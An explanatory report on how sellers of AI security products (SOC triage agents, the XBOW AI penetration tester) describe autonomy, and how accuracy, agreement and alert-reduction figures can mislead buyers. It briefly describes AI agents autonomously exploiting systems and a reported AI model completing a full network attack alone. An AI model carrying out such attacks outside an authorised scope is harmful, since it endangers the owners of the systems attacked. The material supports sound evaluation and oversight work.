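# Vendor incentives and claims of autonomy in AI security products

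## What AI security products do and what "autonomous" can mean

AI security products are programs that use machine learning, and increasingly large language models, to do work that security analysts otherwise do by hand. They sort alerts, investigate them and sometimes block an account or disconnect a machine from the network. Related products probe a customer's own systems for weaknesses, as an attacker would. Sellers describe many products of both kinds as autonomous. Buyers care whether a product is autonomous because that affects how many people they need to check its work. But the word has no settled meaning, and sellers apply it both to programs that close alerts with nobody watching and to services in which a person takes part in every job.

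The defensive products are usually sold to security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. These teams struggle with the volume of alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which such teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

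### One alert, from detection to response

Suppose someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at two in the morning from a country where the company has no staff. In the hour before, the same internet address tried one common password on three hundred other accounts. Security staff call this a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few passwords on many accounts to avoid locking any of them.

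Once people have written the rules, detection needs no human involvement. The login system writes a record, and a central log system compares it with the rules and raises an alert when one matches.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is a real attack or can be closed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts do the initial sorting, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden attackers and do forensic work. For the payroll login, a Tier 1 analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling and whether she has signed in from that country before. A product can fetch the same facts in seconds if someone has given it access to the records.

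If nothing explains the login, a Tier 2 analyst investigates. The analyst checks whether the attacker got past the second login factor, whether the account has a new inbox rule that hides replies from the bank, and whether the same address got into any other account. The analyst may simply phone the clerk. The analyst then decides whether the login was malicious or benign. A language-model product can run most of these searches, use each result to choose the next search, and write out its reasons.

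Response is the step with consequences outside the SOC. An analyst ends the open sessions, resets the password, disables the account and perhaps isolates the clerk's laptop through endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that records activity and can block attacks. Products can do all of this too. But if the login was only the clerk on holiday, disabling her account on payday is a serious mistake.

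Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent fits the example closely. Its supported alerts include password sprays and accounts compromised after one. When an alert appears, the agent gathers evidence and issues a verdict with an explanation. If the verdict is "false alarm", the agent closes the alert without human review, which is called auto-closure. If the verdict is "malicious", it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The agent therefore handles triage and much of the investigation, while people handle the response.

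### Counting the errors

The product produces a false positive if it judges the login malicious when it was the clerk on holiday, and a false negative if it judges the login benign when it was an attacker. Recall is the share of real attacks that the product catches, and precision is the share of its malicious verdicts that are right. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it judges malicious. The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks.

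The base rate does most of the damage. Take 10,000 login alerts of which 10 are real attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. A product with 90% recall catches nine of them. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, it adds about 100 false positives, so only 9 of its 109 malicious verdicts are right and its precision is about 8%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

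Researchers call neglecting this arithmetic the base-rate fallacy, and Ndichu and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with applying the idea to security alerts. They also cite measurements from one working SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, the same product's precision falls below 1%. Other SOCs may have different rates, but precision of this order explains why analysts stop reading alerts.

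The percentage of closures that are correct can make a product that closes alerts look better than it is. In the example with ten attacks, the product closes 9,891 alerts, one of which is an attack, so 99.99% of its closures are correct. A product that closed everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and would miss every attack. A buyer who is about to let a product close alerts alone needs to know its recall, which is harder to measure because nobody checks the closed alerts for attacks.

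### Automation, autonomy and the levels between

*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) distinguishes automation, in which a system follows predefined rules under considerable human control, from autonomy, in which it makes its own decisions in changing and unpredictable conditions. In the payroll login example, a script that disables any account after a login from a listed country is automation, while a program that reads the alert, searches for inbox rules and disables the account after finding one is autonomous.

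The script also acts without human approval, which is what many buyers take "autonomous" to mean. But who approves an action is a separate question from who chooses the steps. A fixed script may need no approval even though its steps were set in advance, while an agent may choose every step of an investigation and still need an analyst's approval before it acts on an account.

Published scales try to rank all this along a single dimension. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist at the firm Alias Robotics, proposed six levels for security-testing tools. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) argued that the industry confuses automated with autonomous systems, and that customers who believe a system is autonomous may cut back their checking just when they need it. Mohsin and colleagues built a five-level scale for SOCs. Both scales borrow from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for levels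 of driving automation.

| Level | Mayoral-Vilches, for security testing | Mohsin and colleagues, for SOCs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person works with no tools at all | Analysts read logs and respond by hand |
| 1 | Tools run commands; a person makes every decision | The product scores alerts and recommends actions; analysts decide |
| 2 | A language model suggests a plan; a person carries it out | The product prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions |
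| 3 | The product runs whole attack sequences in well-defined cases; people take the edge cases and check results | The product removes phishing mail and isolates machines; analysts supervise and take the exceptions |
| 4 | The product covers the whole assessment with little intervention, still under oversight | The product runs routine operations from end to end; people audit and set policy |
| 5 | The product does every task in all conditions with no person | No such level |

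The same level number means different things on the two scales. Level 4 is the top of the SOC scale and means that people no longer do routine work, while a person still supervises a Level 4 testing tool. Buyers therefore learn little from an advertised "Level 4" unless the seller names the scale.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should get: A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T). Here C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the product, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. More risk lowers autonomy and more trust raises it, which seems right, but at full trust the formula gives complete autonomy whatever the risk. With both weights at 0.5, complexity at 0.4, trust at 0.6 and risk at its maximum, autonomy is 0.72. That falls within Level 3, yet their own example puts action against privileged accounts at Level 2, where the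 product waits for approval. It is therefore safer to use the formula as a list of factors to consider than to calculate autonomy with it.

### XBOW, a test case

The start-up XBOW makes an AI penetration tester of the same name, a program that tries to break into systems with their owners' permission. In June 2025 the program reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their software, often for money. It went on to lead the global ranking for that year's second quarter, according to Waisman's *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025). XBOW's own account of the climb, *The Road to Top 1*, calls the product "fully autonomous" and says it "requires no human input".

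The same account describes what people did. Staff helped to turn the rules of HackerOne's programmes into a form the software could use, through what the company calls "manual curation". The process had problems, and one programme that forbade automatic scanners removed XBOW. Staff also built a scoring system to pick out promising targets. The product then searched for flaws and exploited them, and automated checks that the company calls validators confirmed the results. For a flaw that lets an attacker plant a script in a web page, for instance, a validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the script ran. XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it.

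XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, made much the same distinction in an interview for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* He said that somebody has to give the product a web address and perhaps login details, and then "off it goes". He added that a task needing more than 100 attempts is a sign that engineers should adjust the model.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that XBOW's human review rules out Level 5, because anyone who can veto the output at any point is part of the system. He sees the validators as scripted tests that help against false positives but can't replace judgement in novel cases. His firm has a stake because it makes CAI, a rival tool. He places CAI at Level 4, although it also has a human supervisor.

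Another difficulty with his scale is that it measures breadth as well as independence, so a low level does not necessarily mean that a product relies on people. The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is mitigation, meaning countermeasures to the flaws a tool finds. A tool that planned, scanned and exploited without human involvement would stay at Level 3 if it did not also handle mitigation.

Some of the human steps in XBOW's process count less than others against a claim of autonomy. Human penetration testers do not choose their own targets either; the client does. The venue required review before submission, so the review does not show that the product needed it. The number of findings the reviewers rejected would settle whether it did, but that number is missing from XBOW's account. De Moor put the false-positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. If that is the rate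 before staff review, even a few per cent would leave dozens of wrong reports in a thousand for people to catch.

The results were good, but not as good as XBOW's summary suggested. The company wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real issue. In its own breakdown of nearly 1,060 reports, 130 were resolved and 303 were accepted after triage, but 208 were duplicates, 209 were classed by owners as merely informative, 36 were not applicable and 125 were still waiting for review. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that such tools excel in volume but not yet in business impact. Casey Ellis, founder of the competing platform Bugcrowd, called XBOW's workflow "autonomous within the scope you set for it". That fits the evidence better than the company's phrase, because the product ran alone from target to working exploit but the campaign as a whole did not.

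Mayoral-Vilches wrote in 2025 that no Level 5 system existed, and there is still no system that is fully autonomous at every task in all conditions. But *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, reports that a leading AI model can now carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself. A claim of full autonomy over one bounded job is therefore no longer implausible on its face.

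The vocabulary has not become more exact. XBOW's current sales page offers "fully autonomous attacks" within a scope, impact level and testing window set by the customer, who can also choose to have a person approve the first run. In *AI-Augmented Pentesting*, Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity sells a service built on the same XBOW product but calls every engagement "human-led", with senior staff reviewing the work. The security-testing firm Cobalt calls its service Autonomous Pentest even though experienced human testers take part in every engagement, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing*.

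### One product, several degrees of autonomy

A single autonomy level for a whole product hides differences between tasks that a buyer has to manage. Mohsin and colleagues assign autonomy by task: 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking an internet address known to be malicious, 0.4 to 0.7 for classifying phishing mail with human review, and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw. In their examples, a Level 3 product deletes phishing messages from mailboxes on its own, while a Level 2 product must wait for an analyst before acting on a privileged account.

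Microsoft's products show the same unevenness. The triage agent closes false phishing reports on its own, and that function is generally available. Its handling of login alerts was still in preview, according to documentation saved in May 2026. For those alerts, Microsoft asks customers to give the agent permission to read security data and manage alerts. None of these permissions would let it disable the payroll clerk's account.

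A different Microsoft function, automatic attack disruption, acts while an attack is under way. Its standard actions include "Disable user", which suspends a compromised account automatically. Customers control how much is automated through settings for groups of devices, where Microsoft recommends full automatic remediation. Attack disruption also runs without manual approval at the "semi" level, where an administrator might expect to approve each action. Only "no automated response" excludes a device group from automatic containment. Administrators can also exempt named user accounts from automatic responses. Microsoft says its experts review AI decisions and its staff cover anomalous behaviour around the clock.

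So whether this supplier's products are autonomous depends on the action. They can close a phishing report on their own. The triage agent can't disable the clerk's account on its own, but attack disruption might, depending on a setting that somebody chose, perhaps years earlier.

### Autonowashing and agent washing

"Autonowashing", or overstating a product's autonomy, is a term first used about cars. Liza Dixon, then a doctoral candidate studying how people interact with automation, coined it in a reply to a tweet, according to The Autonocast's *Liza Dixon on Autonowashing and More*. Dixon (2020), in *Autonowashing*, proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, because marketing and media descriptions of partly automated vehicles were affecting what drivers believed the cars could do and how they used them. The paper's definition, reproduced in O'Toole (2021), *Word: Autonowashing*, a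 post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, covers unverified or misleading claims that misrepresent "the appropriate level of human supervision" a product requires. The term applies even to someone who repeats a false claim in good faith.

Dixon's test applies to security with little change, and "autonomy-washing" here means marketing that misstates how much human supervision a product needs. A seller who states plainly which steps people perform is not autonomy-washing, even if the product ranks low on any scale of autonomy.

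A different fault is "agent washing", a term the research firm Gartner uses for rebranding older products, such as chatbots and AI assistants, as AI agents when they lack an agent's abilities. In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). The estimate is now well over a year old, and it covers agentic AI in every line of business, so it doesn't show how common agent washing is among security products.

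Either fault can occur without the other. XBOW's product is an agent by any reasonable standard, so the complaint against "requires no human input" is only about supervision. A fixed script that closes alerts with no person involved does run unsupervised, but calling it an agent would be agent washing. *Agent Washing*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, advises companies to distinguish at least four things in their own vocabulary before they use the word "agent" in public: automation, generative assistance, copilots that use tools, and agents that plan several steps or have authority to act.

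### Who sells these products

Large software platform vendors sell AI triage as an addition to security suites that their customers already run. Microsoft is the clearest case. At the 2026 RSA security conference, it announced that it was extending its phishing agent to login and cloud alerts (Microsoft, 2026). Such vendors' platforms already hold the logs that the agent needs to read.

Start-ups sell the agent as the whole product. In March 2026, XBOW (2026) announced raising $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, in a press release that called its product an "autonomous hacker". RunSybil raised $40 million the same month, according to Fortune's *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (2026). Service firms such as Cobalt and Bureau Veritas sell people's time together with the output of an agent, which may come from another company.

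AI laboratories supply many of these sellers with language models. Mayoral-Vilches noted that XBOW's agent runs on models from other American companies, and XBOW now advertises that it sends each task to whichever model is currently best at it. The laboratories are also becoming competitors, since a customer can use a general-purpose model on its own systems instead of buying from a specialist. XBOW devotes a section of its sales page to arguing that a language model alone "is not an offensive security platform".

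## Why sellers gain by claiming autonomy

Any of these sellers can call a product autonomous with little risk, because buyers can rarely check how well it works without supervision. If a product disables a payroll clerk's account by mistake, she complains within the hour, but nobody may notice for months if it closes the alert on a real attack. A month with no reported incidents could mean that the product caught every attack, missed one or faced none.

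### What buyers and sellers know

George Akerlof set out the standard economic model of markets in which sellers know more than buyers in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose a market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the owners know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* applied this model to security products in 2001.

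The same collapse happens with any mix of good and bad cars. If buyers think that a share q of the cars is good, they will pay 1,000 + 2,000q dollars. That is less than the $3,000 that owners of good cars want unless q is 1, so any doubt keeps the good cars off the market. Good cars can still sell if their owners will accept less than buyers think a good car is worth. For example, an owner who would take $2,500 will sell if buyers believe that at least three-quarters of the cars are good.

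*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) describes Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after several wrong passwords. The website Tweakers.net found that it neither erased itself nor encrypted the data. Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick was any better. Sellers of good products in such a market need what economists call a signal, such as a warranty, that sellers of bad products can't afford to copy. But most of the signals buyers had were poor. For example, reviews compared intrusion detection systems by the number of attack signatures each held, and buyers accepted that measure.

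Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejected the assumption that sellers know more than buyers about whether a product works. The maker of a burglar alarm can show that the alarm switches on, but can't show that it reduces burglaries, because burglars look for whatever the tests left out. Grigg uses the term "silver bullet" for a product that people trade when neither side knows whether it works.

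Buyers of silver bullets copy each other. A company that suffers a breach bears the direct loss and the bad publicity, which Grigg thinks often costs more. Suppose three companies each buy a different product. When an attacker gets into one of them, the other two can blame the breach on its lack of the products they bought. Each company can protect itself from that blame by buying all three. After that, no company wants to be the first to drop one, even if critics show that it does little.

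The two models predict different claims. In a market for lemons, sellers of bad products knowingly misrepresent them, while sellers of good products look for expensive ways to prove their quality. In a market for silver bullets, sellers may sincerely believe false claims, and their claims become similar because buyers want what other buyers have. Forcing sellers to disclose what they know would help in a market for lemons, but in a market for silver bullets someone must first measure how well the products work.

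Some evidence suggests that buyers don't know how well their security works. In a study commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, the research firm Forrester found that nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, however many incidents it had suffered. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) conceded that this finding doesn't show which of the two models is right.

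One objection, in a message quoted by Leichter (2007) in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, is that every used car is unique, while security products mostly are not. Copies of a program are identical, so one customer's experience should help the next. That is probably true for ease of installation but less true for detection, because networks and attackers differ and, as Schneier noted, the vendor is selling a new version by the time anyone has tested the old one.

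Each model fits a different part of an autonomy claim. The market for lemons fits false statements about supervision, because the seller knows how many of its own staff review the product's verdicts and how often they overrule them. Grigg's model is a better fit for claims about how many attacks the product misses on a customer's network, because nobody rechecks the closed alerts and the seller may well not know the number.

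### Charging for work replaced

A security operations center that ignores most of its alerts is an obvious customer for a product that promises to do analysts' work. Daylight, which raised $80 million in November 2026, advertises "reducing the need for larger security teams". The start-up 7AI says its agents handle "non-human" tasks, according to CRN's *7AI Raises $130M To Boost Agentic-Powered Security Operations*. It lists alert triage, investigation and response, which human analysts do now.

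Claiming autonomy can raise the price a seller is able to charge. Anderson pointed out that software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards nothing and sellers look for ways to charge for value instead of cost. An analyst's time is a convenient measure of value. Suppose an analyst costs $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes, or $20, on each alert. A product that closes the alert alone saves the whole $20, but if an analyst has to spend 15 minutes checking the verdict, it saves only $5. Over 100,000 alerts a year the difference is $1.5 million, and a seller who claims that nobody needs to check the verdicts can hope to charge for part of it, even if the software is identical.

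Some buyers do cut staff. In a survey of 1,000 security professionals in 17 countries, 37% reported workforce reductions tied to automation, while 18% were hiring more people for work such as overseeing the automation (Exabeam, 2025). Exabeam, which sells SOC software, commissioned the survey from the firm Sapio Research.

### Executives buy and analysts use

The same survey found that 71% of executives believed AI had significantly improved their security teams' productivity, but only 22% of analysts agreed. Only 29% of teams, and 10% of analysts, trusted AI to act on its own. These are opinions, and both groups have reasons to be biased. Executives may want to defend a purchase they backed. Analysts worry about losing their jobs to AI, as ITPro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams* reported, but they also see the false positives that executives don't.

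Steve Wilson, Exabeam's chief AI officer, said that analysts were stuck with tools that "promise autonomy but constantly need tuning and supervision". The complaint is fair, but he used it to promote agentic AI with another claim of autonomy, that it "doesn't wait for instructions".

A newer survey seems at first to show the opposite split. The research firm Omdia surveyed 500 security professionals in February and March 2026 for Rapid7, which sells managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which outside staff monitor a customer's systems. According to Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 97% of respondents reported positive outcomes and 95% said AI was helping with staff shortages. Executives were 1.6 times as likely as operational security managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their security data.

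The sample explains much of this. It was 41% chief security officers and 40% security operations managers, while threat hunters and incident responders made up 3%, or about 15 people. Rapid7 refers to managers in its blog post but to "practitioners" on its download page. The survey therefore provides little information about the people who work with the alerts. It also asked about a different worry. An executive can think a product saves time and still distrust the vendor with the company's data. The two surveys don't contradict each other, and Exabeam's is the better evidence on how analysts see these tools.

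A seller has reason to aim its claims of autonomy at the person who signs the contract, because the saving appears in that person's budget, while analysts do any checking that wasn't counted against it. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know are second-rate from well-known suppliers, because that is the safest choice for their own careers if something goes wrong.

### Research firms and the reports they sell

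Executives who can't test products themselves turn to research firms such as Gartner, Forrester and Omdia. These firms sort products into categories, compare the sellers and charge buyers for the results. They also earn money from the sellers, which subscribe to their research, commission surveys and buy the right to give copies of reports to prospective customers.

Sellers in the same product category have a reason to use the same words. If buyers shortlist "AI SOC" products, a company that describes its product as an alert sorter with human reviewers may be left out. Sellers also try to shape the category. Torq, which sells autonomous agents for security operations, said its latest funding would help it "define and dominate" the AI SOC market, The Jerusalem Post reported.

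Sellers can use a ranking to advertise something it did not measure. Exabeam's *From Hype to Help* (2025), the web page for a survey the company paid for, has a banner saying that Gartner named Exabeam a Leader in a Magic Quadrant. Magic Quadrants are charts of the sellers in a category, which Gartner produces as its own research and licenses sellers to use. This one covered SIEM, the central log systems that raise alerts, so the ranking is not evidence that any AI product can work alone.

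Rapid7 calls Omdia's survey "independent" although Rapid7 commissioned it. That survey and Exabeam's both support products their sponsors wanted to sell, though this doesn't make the numbers false. Exabeam recommends agentic AI, and Rapid7 reports that 86% of respondents see a clear advantage in AI-enabled MDR. Research firms sometimes challenge vendors' claims too, as Gartner did when it estimated that few vendors claiming to sell agentic AI really did.

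### What investors pay for

Investors also have a reason to like autonomy. A company that needs another analyst for every few dozen customers has costs that rise with its sales. If software does the work alone, each new customer adds much less cost, and investors usually pay more for such a business. A start-up that admits how much of the work its staff do risks being valued as a service firm.

Investors have put large sums into AI security companies. Horizon3.ai raised $250 million at a valuation above $2 billion for "autonomous pentesting", according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). Tenex, which uses AI to defend customers against attacks, raised the same amount at a valuation above $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026). Torq raised $140 million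 at a valuation of $1.2 billion.

These figures show that investors want AI security companies, but not how much the word "autonomous" added, because investors also look at sales, founders and customers. Daylight, for example, says openly that it combines AI agents with human experts, and a Goldman Sachs fund still led its latest round. Exaforce, which raised $125 million at a reported valuation of $725 million, also backs its agents with a managed service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic SOC startup Exaforce closes $125M round at reported $725M valuation* (2026).

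Sellers then cite the valuation to buyers. After the press covered its funding, Torq wrote that "the market has officially declared" the AI SOC to be the future of security operations. A bet on that future by a handful of investors is poor evidence of whether the product catches attacks.

Pressure to grow early gives sellers another reason to claim autonomy. Anderson described software markets in which the first company to win many customers tends to keep them, because leaving is expensive. A standard result in the economics of such markets is that a company's customer base is worth the total cost of switching for all its customers. If 200 customers would each have to spend $100,000 to move to a rival, the base is worth about $20 million. A company can therefore profit by selling its autonomous product now and finishing it later.

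### Fast attackers and the case for fast defence

Claims about attackers help vendors sell autonomous defence. If attacks run at machine speed, a defence that waits for people looks too slow. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Kai raises $125M to build agent-driven AI security platform* (2026) describes a product whose agents act "without requiring continuous human intervention", which Kai offers as an answer to automated attacks. Exaforce argues in Help Net Security's *Exaforce raises $125 million to respond to AI-powered attacks* that security teams need systems that respond faster than people can.

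Such claims can go far beyond the evidence. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the other two at Safe Security, which sells cyber-risk management.

The paper attributes 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks in its data from 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI. The eight groups it lists account for exactly 2,272 attacks, so it counted every attack by those groups, whether or not AI played any part. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period studied. It also calls WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered, although both were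 2017 worms that spread by following fixed instructions.

Their advice to defenders included "Autonomous and Deceptive Defense Systems", and they cited an article on Safe Security's own website when discussing AI-driven risk assessment, though they also called for human oversight. The trade press was less careful. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

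MIT Sloan withdrew the paper later that year after security researchers criticized it. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware groups, calling it "almost complete nonsense". Michael Siegel replied that a revision was coming and that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which still recommends autonomous defensive systems.

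The faulty count does not rule out automated attacks. Booz Allen's report of an AI model carrying out a complete attack on a real network supports the sellers' warning much better than anything in the MIT paper does.

Sellers also argue that waiting for human approval is dangerous, and in some cases they are clearly right. Suppose the intruder in the payroll clerk's account needs 20 minutes to redirect the next salary payments. The product flags the intrusion in one minute and could disable the account a minute later. If the analyst on call takes 40 minutes to wake up, read the alert and approve the action, the intruder will already have redirected the payments.

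Whether to wait depends on how often the product is wrong. If the analyst would eventually make the right decision, acting at once is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that a malicious verdict is right, H is the harm an attacker does during the wait, and F is the harm of locking out an innocent user. In the earlier example of 10,000 login alerts, only 9 of 109 malicious verdicts were right. At that precision, H would have to be more than eleven times F. A stolen administrator's account might well meet that condition, but the clerk's account on payday might not. The condition is easier to meet when precision is higher or when the action is easy to undo, such as ending a session.

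Speed is a strong argument for automating containment, but a weaker one for much else that sellers call autonomous. Closing a false alarm quickly doesn't stop an attacker, though it may free an analyst to reach a real attack sooner. Speed also doesn't require an AI agent once an alert has been judged a real attack, since a fixed script can disable an account just as fast.

### What restrains the claims

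Competitors have the knowledge and the motive to challenge a claim of autonomy. Two of the people who publicly disputed how autonomous XBOW's product was, Mayoral-Vilches and Casey Ellis, came from rival businesses. Some companies use scepticism in their marketing. Rapid7 tells buyers that using AI no longer sets a supplier apart, and reports that 55% of respondents expect an MDR provider to show how its AI reaches decisions. Rapid7 wants to be that provider, but buyers can demand the same explanation from any seller.

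Customers can also refuse to renew. John Neystadt, commenting on Schneier's essay, pointed out that a used-car seller never sees the buyer again, while a software company needs its customers to come back and soon loses its reputation if it sells them lemons. The threat of non-renewal should work fairly well against false claims about labour, because a SOC that bought a product to save analysts' time will know within months whether they still spend their days checking its work. It works poorly against claims about detection, because customers can't punish failures they never discover. The switching costs that Anderson described also keep some unhappy customers from leaving.

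Liability could make sellers pay for failures that don't affect renewals. Another of Schneier's readers suggested that the maker of a secure memory stick should promise $10,000 to any owner whose data a thief managed to read. Grigg found that sellers instead used contracts and disclaimers to take back the promises in their marketing. Anderson's evidence that liability matters comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud.

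## How an autonomy claim is put together

Most autonomy claims join a verb, such as "decides" or "acts", to a number that suggests the product needs little help. The numbers are usually true in some sense, but a buyer has to find out what they measure. In February 2025, CrowdStrike, one of the largest sellers of EDR software, launched an alert triage product called Charlotte AI Detection Triage. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) advertised over 98% accuracy and an average of more than 40 hours of manual work eliminated per week, both with footnotes that change what the figures mean.

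### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate. For example, a SOC might receive 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of which are attacks, and be considering four tools to buy.

| Tool | Attacks caught a day | False alarms a day | Accuracy | Attacks missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every alert | 0 | 0 | 99% | 3,650 |
| Is right 98% of the time on attacks and on harmless alerts | 9.8 | 19.8 | 98% | 73 |
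| Flags every attack and 20 harmless alerts | 10 | 20 | 98% | 0 |
| Flags 10 harmless alerts and no attacks | 0 | 10 | 98% | 3,650 |

The tool that closes everything has the highest accuracy but is worthless because it catches no attacks. The makers of the other three could all advertise 98%, even though one of those tools catches every attack and another catches none. Most readers of an advertisement probably picture the tool in the second row, but even that tool misses an attack every five days, and two-thirds of its "malicious" verdicts are false alarms.

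One intrusion often raises several alerts, so the 73 missed attacks a year are not 73 successful break-ins. If the tool's mistakes were independent, it would miss two alerts from the same intrusion only once in 2,500 times, but they probably aren't. An attacker who signs in with a stolen but valid password may look harmless in both alerts for the same reason.

The same tool looks better where attacks are more common. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 5.8% of AI-related alerts were genuine risks and 94.1% were noise. On alerts like these, about three-quarters of the tool's malicious verdicts would be right, compared with a third in the example. A vendor can therefore improve a result without changing the product by testing it on a sample with more attacks.

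An average also doesn't show where the mistakes fall. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day* takes its title from a "99% accurate" product, which would make that many mistakes if it handled 10,000 alerts a day. D3, which competes in this market, argues that the serious errors come from language models completing a familiar pattern when part of the evidence is missing. If so, a customer with patchy logs will see more errors than the advertised average, concentrated in the systems it monitors worst.

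Some products can also label an alert "uncertain". If a product gives verdicts on 600 of 1,000 alerts and passes the other 400 to analysts, its maker can calculate accuracy from the 600 alone. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes an experiment in which the model that was best at spotting attacks marked every harmless case as uncertain, so it would have saved analysts no work on false alarms.

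### Agreement with the vendor's own analysts

CrowdStrike defines its 98% figure in a footnote as the share of Charlotte AI's decisions that match those of Falcon Complete, the company's own MDR team. The figure therefore measures agreement with the vendor's staff, who also make mistakes, rather than accuracy in the sense used above.

When there are only two possible verdicts, a product that agrees with the analysts on 98% of alerts has a true accuracy within two percentage points of theirs. If the analysts are right 95% of the time, the product is right between 93% and 97% of the time. This is a good result if the analysts are better than the customer's own. An expert team's verdict is often the best reference available, since nobody has a list of which alerts were really attacks.

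But CrowdStrike also trained the product on past decisions by Falcon Complete's analysts. If those analysts habitually dismiss some kind of attack, the product may learn to dismiss it too, and each shared mistake will count as a success. High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly all alerts are harmless. If the analysts judged 99% of the sample benign, a program that always answered "benign" would agree with them 99% of the time. The press release does not give the mix of alerts behind the 98%.

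CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports 82.6% overall accuracy for a model the company trained to triage alerts, compared with roughly 55% to 71% for leading general-purpose models. This result doesn't refute the 98% figure, because the two come from different tests. The newer test is more useful to a buyer in one respect, because CrowdStrike reports recall separately for real threats and harmless alerts.

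### Alert reduction

Alert reduction compares the number of alerts that reach a person with the number received. Taylor, Odum and colleagues (2026), in an analyst report that profiles the vendor Exaforce, write that several AI-based MDR providers say about 3% of alerts need a person. They add that this share varies by customer. One of the four authors works for an investment fund.

In the 1,000-alert example, 3% is 30 alerts a day. The tool that is right 98% of the time sends people 29.6, so its maker could make this claim truthfully while the tool missed 73 attacks a year. The maker of a tool that picked 30 alerts at random could make the same claim, though that tool would miss more than 3,500. Vendors can also reduce the count without deciding whether any alert is an attack. Merging five alerts about one laptop into a single incident cuts their number by 80%.

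In Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached*, Merlin Gillespie, chief technology officer of the security company Cybanetix, says alert reduction is the vendor metric most likely to obscure risk. Alerts may drop because the product has got better at recognising harmless events, or only because it is suppressing more signals.

A suppressed alert leaves no human decision to check afterwards. A report by the analyst Oliver Rochford, produced with Daylight and summarised in Security Boulevard's *Oliver Rochford in Collaboration With Daylight Security* (2026), describes suppression as the least visible of the high-stakes decisions these products make. A product typically gives each alert a confidence score and acts when the score passes a threshold. The vendor usually sets that threshold, and an update can change it mid-contract without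 the customer knowing. A vendor could therefore increase its alert reduction overnight without making the product any better at telling attacks from harmless events. Rochford asks providers to make each suppression visible, with its confidence score, so that customers can audit it.

### Faster investigations and hours saved

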